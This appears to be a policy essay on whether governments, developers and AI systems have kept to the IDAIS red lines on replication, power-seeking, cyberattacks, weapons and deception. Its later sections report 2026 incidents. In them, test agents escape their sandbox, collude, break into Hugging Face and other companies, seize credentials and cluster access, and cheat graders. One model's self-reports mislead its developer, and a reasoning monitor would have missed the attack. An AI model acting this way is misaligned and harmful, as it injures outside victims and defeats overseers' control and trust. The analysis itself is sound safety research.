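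Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the full text. The signatories mainly warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would within a year have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They reported that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and complete in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. They thought some damage was now likely because preparations had lagged. The wording is more pessimistic in the Chinese text, where they call the damage hard to avoid.

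A forecast with a date is unusual for the series, and useful because anyone can check it in April 2027. In June 2026 the heads of the British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies gave a similar warning, that attackers could be using powerful AI models within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). But that article also describes fears that China and other hostile states will catch up with American AI, whereas the London signatories wanted the United States and China to lead the defence together.

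Their boldest proposal is for governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted the thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". These would trigger action, unlike the thresholds that Clymer and colleagues proposed for automated AI research, which explicitly would not. A delay gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses that a new model can find. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer can't recall them. The signatories did not specify whether the compact would be a treaty, a domestic law or a contract, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

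Biological misuse was the second subject, and the signatories expected it to follow more slowly. They reported that frontier systems now did better than experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, after doing much worse two years earlier. By mid-2025 AI systems could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, though that still falls short of helping them make a weapon. The signatories asked governments to require companies that synthesise DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their orders, and asked developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.

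The London statement adapts two of the Beijing lines. The Beijing line on cyberattacks covers only systems that attack "autonomously", whereas the London signatories were mainly worried about criminals who direct the AI themselves. The Beijing line on weapons does not specify who receives the AI's help or what they could have done without it. The London signatories wanted separate evaluations of the help a system gives to experts and to non-experts, and they cited controlled studies that compare AI assistance with internet access alone. They covered only biological weapons, not chemical or nuclear ones.

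They also moved away from treating red lines as absolute limits. The ability to find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and the people repairing it, and a strict ban would deny the tools to defenders too. The signatories therefore wanted developers to give validated defenders early access to powerful models, and vetted researchers access to dangerous biological capabilities. But restricting access protects the public only if the checks on users work, and the signatories described the safeguards then in use as "far from adequate".

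The London statement gives little attention to the Beijing red lines on replication, power-seeking and deception. The signatories mentioned loss of control only at the end, where they presented the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning of what might happen with increasingly autonomous systems. They probably chose this emphasis because cybersecurity seemed more urgent, not because they had changed their minds about the red lines. Even so, a government that read only the London statement would learn almost nothing about how to deal with a model that deceives its developer.

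### Who should pay for safety?

At Ditchley Park and in Beijing, the signatories wanted a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety. IDAIS's official version of the Venice text omits that number and proposes global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. In the version Gardels published, supposedly in full, the funds eventually reach a third. He may have had an earlier draft, in which case the participants removed the number late. HongJiang Zhang, who had publicly suggested 10 or 15% that spring, took part in Venice, and "a significant fraction" could cover either his figure or a third.

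The two demands also differ in who would pay and who would do the research. Under the earlier one, companies would spend more on their own safety research, and the researchers would still answer to the company. The Venice funds would collect money from governments, philanthropists and companies for independent research. If the world spent $300 billion a year on AI research and development, the funds would need a third of that, or $100 billion a year. The London signatories asked governments to fund sustained safety research but did not propose a share.

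The argument for common funds is that AI safety is a global public good, so each country is tempted to let the others pay. The Ditchley Park text published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI cited this idea as a reason for public and private investment and for sharing safety advances widely. The Venice statement used the idea as its title and cited it as a reason for global governance. Its signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

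That separation is not always possible. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company has good reason to pay for it and little reason to give it away. Verification fits the description better, because few companies would profit from it directly and it is much more useful to each country if the others trust it too.

Chinese officials use a similar phrase for AI itself. On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in the same city that AI should be an international public good, as Concordia AI reported. He connected the idea with helping developing countries build their own capabilities. Sharing AI can conflict with sharing safety, because open-weight models are one of the easiest ways to give poorer countries access to AI, but they are also the models whose release the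 London signatories most wanted developers to be ready to delay.

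## Have governments, developers and AI systems kept to the red lines?

No government or major developer is known to have adopted the Beijing list. Some companies have promised to set limits of their own, a Chinese laboratory has published a risk framework, and the United States and China have agreed to talk. AI systems have probably crossed three of the five lines: those on replication, power-seeking and cyberattacks. The other two, on weapons and deception, are worded too loosely to tell whether AI systems have crossed them.

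### What companies promised

Two months after the Beijing meeting, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), they pledged to produce safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds that would trigger action. The Venice participants proposed a similar procedure later that year. But each Seoul signatory decides for itself how much risk is too much, whereas the Beijing lines were meant to be the same for everyone.

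Only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at the time. Its head had signed the Beijing statement in March. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined in February 2025, and 01.AI's founder had been present when the scientists presented their red lines in Beijing. The Beijing meeting may have encouraged these companies to sign, though a Chinese company might also sign simply to be seen alongside the leading Western ones. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described compliance worldwide as patchy and found that none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised.

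Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed a domestic version, which came from an industry alliance under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A new version in July 2025 included a little more about frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it.

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released the framework that most closely matches the dialogues' own scheme. It has red lines that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, much like the Venice thresholds. The laboratory tested current models and found that none had crossed a red line, but some reasoning models had crossed the yellow lines for self-replication and strategic deception. The framework is much easier to apply than the Beijing list because it comes with tests, but it is voluntary. It is also little evidence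 that outsiders have adopted the idea, since the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue that same month.

### What governments agreed

In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech (*Full text*, 2026) that asked countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she is not sure he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders take the subject more seriously now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier.

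Xi also wanted early-warning and emergency-response systems, which the Venice signatories would have welcomed. But he did not name anything that an AI system must never do.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and says both leaders agreed on the term, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. However, *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Trade negotiators did part of the groundwork when they discussed AI in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

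The White House did not say what counts as an incident. In earlier talks the American side had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which might not include an AI system breaking into a private company. The channel is more like the Venice plan for emergencies, under which national authorities would warn one another, than the Beijing list, because a government can report an incident without agreeing that anyone should have prevented it. The next round of talks was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

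More than 200 people, including AI researchers and former heads of state, had asked for much more. Their Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in 2025 and supported by Bengio, Russell and Yi Zeng, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, such an agreement looks very unlikely. After the September deal, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan also reports. Xi wants a global framework with an important role for the United Nations, so the two governments disagree about whether to have global rules.

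Advocates of red lines haven't settled on a list either. The Future Society reports that participants at the 2025 Athens Roundtable identified seven areas but didn't fully agree on the specific lines. The areas included loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. They also included lethal autonomous weapons and human rights, which would make agreement between Washington and Beijing even harder.

### Did the dialogues influence any of this?

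A policy may resemble the Beijing list without having been influenced by it. In 2021, two years before the first dialogue, China's science ministry published ethical norms for keeping AI under human control at all times. Xi used almost the same wording in 2026. Xue Lan, who later signed the Beijing statement, chaired the advisory body behind the 2021 norms, so the idea could have passed from Chinese policy to the dialogues rather than the other way round.

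The best evidence of influence is a text from February 2025. A group of Chinese institutions had formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. Singer and colleagues reprint a document from its launch in Paris. It calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could be catastrophic. (The Chinese version asks for early warning but does not mention thresholds.)

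One of the association's sentences follows the Beijing statement very closely. In Beijing, IDAIS wanted governments to have "visibility into the most advanced AI" and the means to stem the "distribution and operation" of dangerous models. The association wants the international community to keep abreast of the most advanced systems and be able to curb the "proliferation and operation" of dangerous models. The Chinese text is even closer, because it uses a word meaning "distribution" where the English has "proliferation". The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, as Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng all helped to build the association and had all taken part in the dialogues.

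So the dialogues probably shaped the document, but it is much less clear that they led to the association. Singer and colleagues trace its origin to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes and Chinese experts began to want one too. They mention the Ditchley Park statement as only one of several international influences. Guest also co-wrote the 2023 guide for organisers of such dialogues, so he had no obvious reason to play them down. IDAIS may have mattered more through its people than its texts. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly urged China to create an institute in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*

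The association had little power. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems broke into real companies' computers during safety tests. These incidents are much better evidence about the red lines than most laboratory experiments, because the victims were real and nobody had planned the attacks on them.

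OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to break into software and retrieve hidden answers. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. From 10 July, agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for solutions. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials and some private data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents broke into four accounts on four outside services in total.

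Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found in July. Anthropic later identified a fourth. Its Claude models had also been looking for hidden answers. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

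The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Replication: crossed. Improvement: undecidable

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two models that anyone can download had made working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. The researchers gave each model software for running commands, told it to replicate itself and left it to do so.

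The Beijing line is about what a system is able to do, so it can be crossed even if the instruction counted as human approval and the software as human assistance. A model that can copy itself when told to can presumably do so without being told. It could easily get the opportunity, since anyone can put a downloadable model on a server along with its files. The line applies to every AI system, so one such model is enough to cross it.

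AI models can copy files much more easily than they can keep running without human help. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests found that models could rent servers and extract model files from weakly protected systems, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Models seem to have improved at some of this. Mythos 5 registered an account on a public software repository after several failed attempts, and OpenAI's agents spent days inside other companies' systems. Still, Anthropic reports that no Claude model copied itself to an outside system in the three incidents it disclosed in July.

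Improvement is harder to judge because people and AI systems now do AI research together. For example, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, far more than its staff could have read, to look for further incidents. Anthropic ordered the search and decided what to do with the results. That approval would be enough under a rule about conduct, but the red line prohibits the ability to improve without people, and supervised work doesn't show how far the system would get alone.

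Without anyone's approval, OpenAI's agents pooled their work and computing power and became far more capable together than any of them was alone. The Beijing line includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", but it is unclear whether a group of agents counts as a new AI system. The signatories didn't define the term, and in early 2024 they may not have had this case in mind.

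A developer can also approve a training run without approving what the model learns from it. OpenAI approved one run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. During that run, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training reinforced this behavior, which OpenAI did not want.

### Power-seeking: crossed

The OpenAI incident clearly crossed this line, although the word "unduly" makes many other cases hard to judge. The agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. In its reasoning, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but the group carried on.

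The best defence of the agents is that they wanted test answers, not power. Their motive matters for predicting what they might do next, but the red line applies to actions such as taking over a server, even when the agent's aim is to cheat on a test.

Anthropic's incidents are less clear. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or coordinated with other agents. One model, an internal research system, stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the incident, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

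### Weapons: undecidable

In a trial Anthropic published in May 2025, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored an average of 63% on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

A score two and a half times as high certainly looks like a "substantial" increase in ability, but nobody in the trial had to carry out a plan. The trial was also about acquiring weapons, whereas the Beijing line is about designing them. Models have improved since then, as the London signatories pointed out, but whether they cross the line still depends on the user and the baseline, which the Beijing text doesn't specify.

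### Cyberattacks: crossed, although nobody has reported serious losses

The attacks count as autonomous because the models chose the real victims themselves, although people had told them to attack something. OpenAI concluded that its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

It is more doubtful that the incidents did enough harm to cross the line, which requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Neither developer has reported losses on that scale. In the case Anthropic considered its most serious, Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of a company's production data and deleted records. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Hugging Face suffered a much deeper intrusion. The largest loss may have been OpenAI's own, because it delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

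What happened therefore probably falls short of the harm clause, but the line prohibits systems that are *able* to carry out such attacks. Although the agents at Hugging Face weren't trying to do damage, they had the equivalent of administrator access to several clusters of servers, which would have let them destroy or disable much of what was running there.

Developers can reply that they had removed the usual safeguards for these tests. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. This is good reason to think that customers' versions are safer, and it might be enough under the more lenient Venice approach. But the Beijing line makes no exception for systems a company doesn't release, and filters on a company's servers can't control an open-weight model that someone else runs. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities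 soon.

### Deception: undecidable

Developers clearly misunderstood how likely their models were to cross the other red lines, but it is unclear whether the models consistently caused that misunderstanding.

The explanation at OpenAI seems to be largely human. In late May, one team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

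Anthropic's case is closer to the line. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence the model saw each time. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that an automated monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

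What Mythos 5 wrote misled its designers for several weeks about why it had done harm, and therefore about how likely it was to do so again. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide the harmful actions, and only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The model may have been as mistaken as Anthropic was. One such case is also far from enough to show that a model misleads its designers "consistently", as the red line specifies.

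Better tests would help, but only to a limited extent. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this serious because none had mixed signs of simulation and reality in a task with no legitimate solution. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a similar reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. This result doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

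On the public evidence, nobody can show that a system has crossed this line, and passing an evaluation wouldn't prove that it hasn't.
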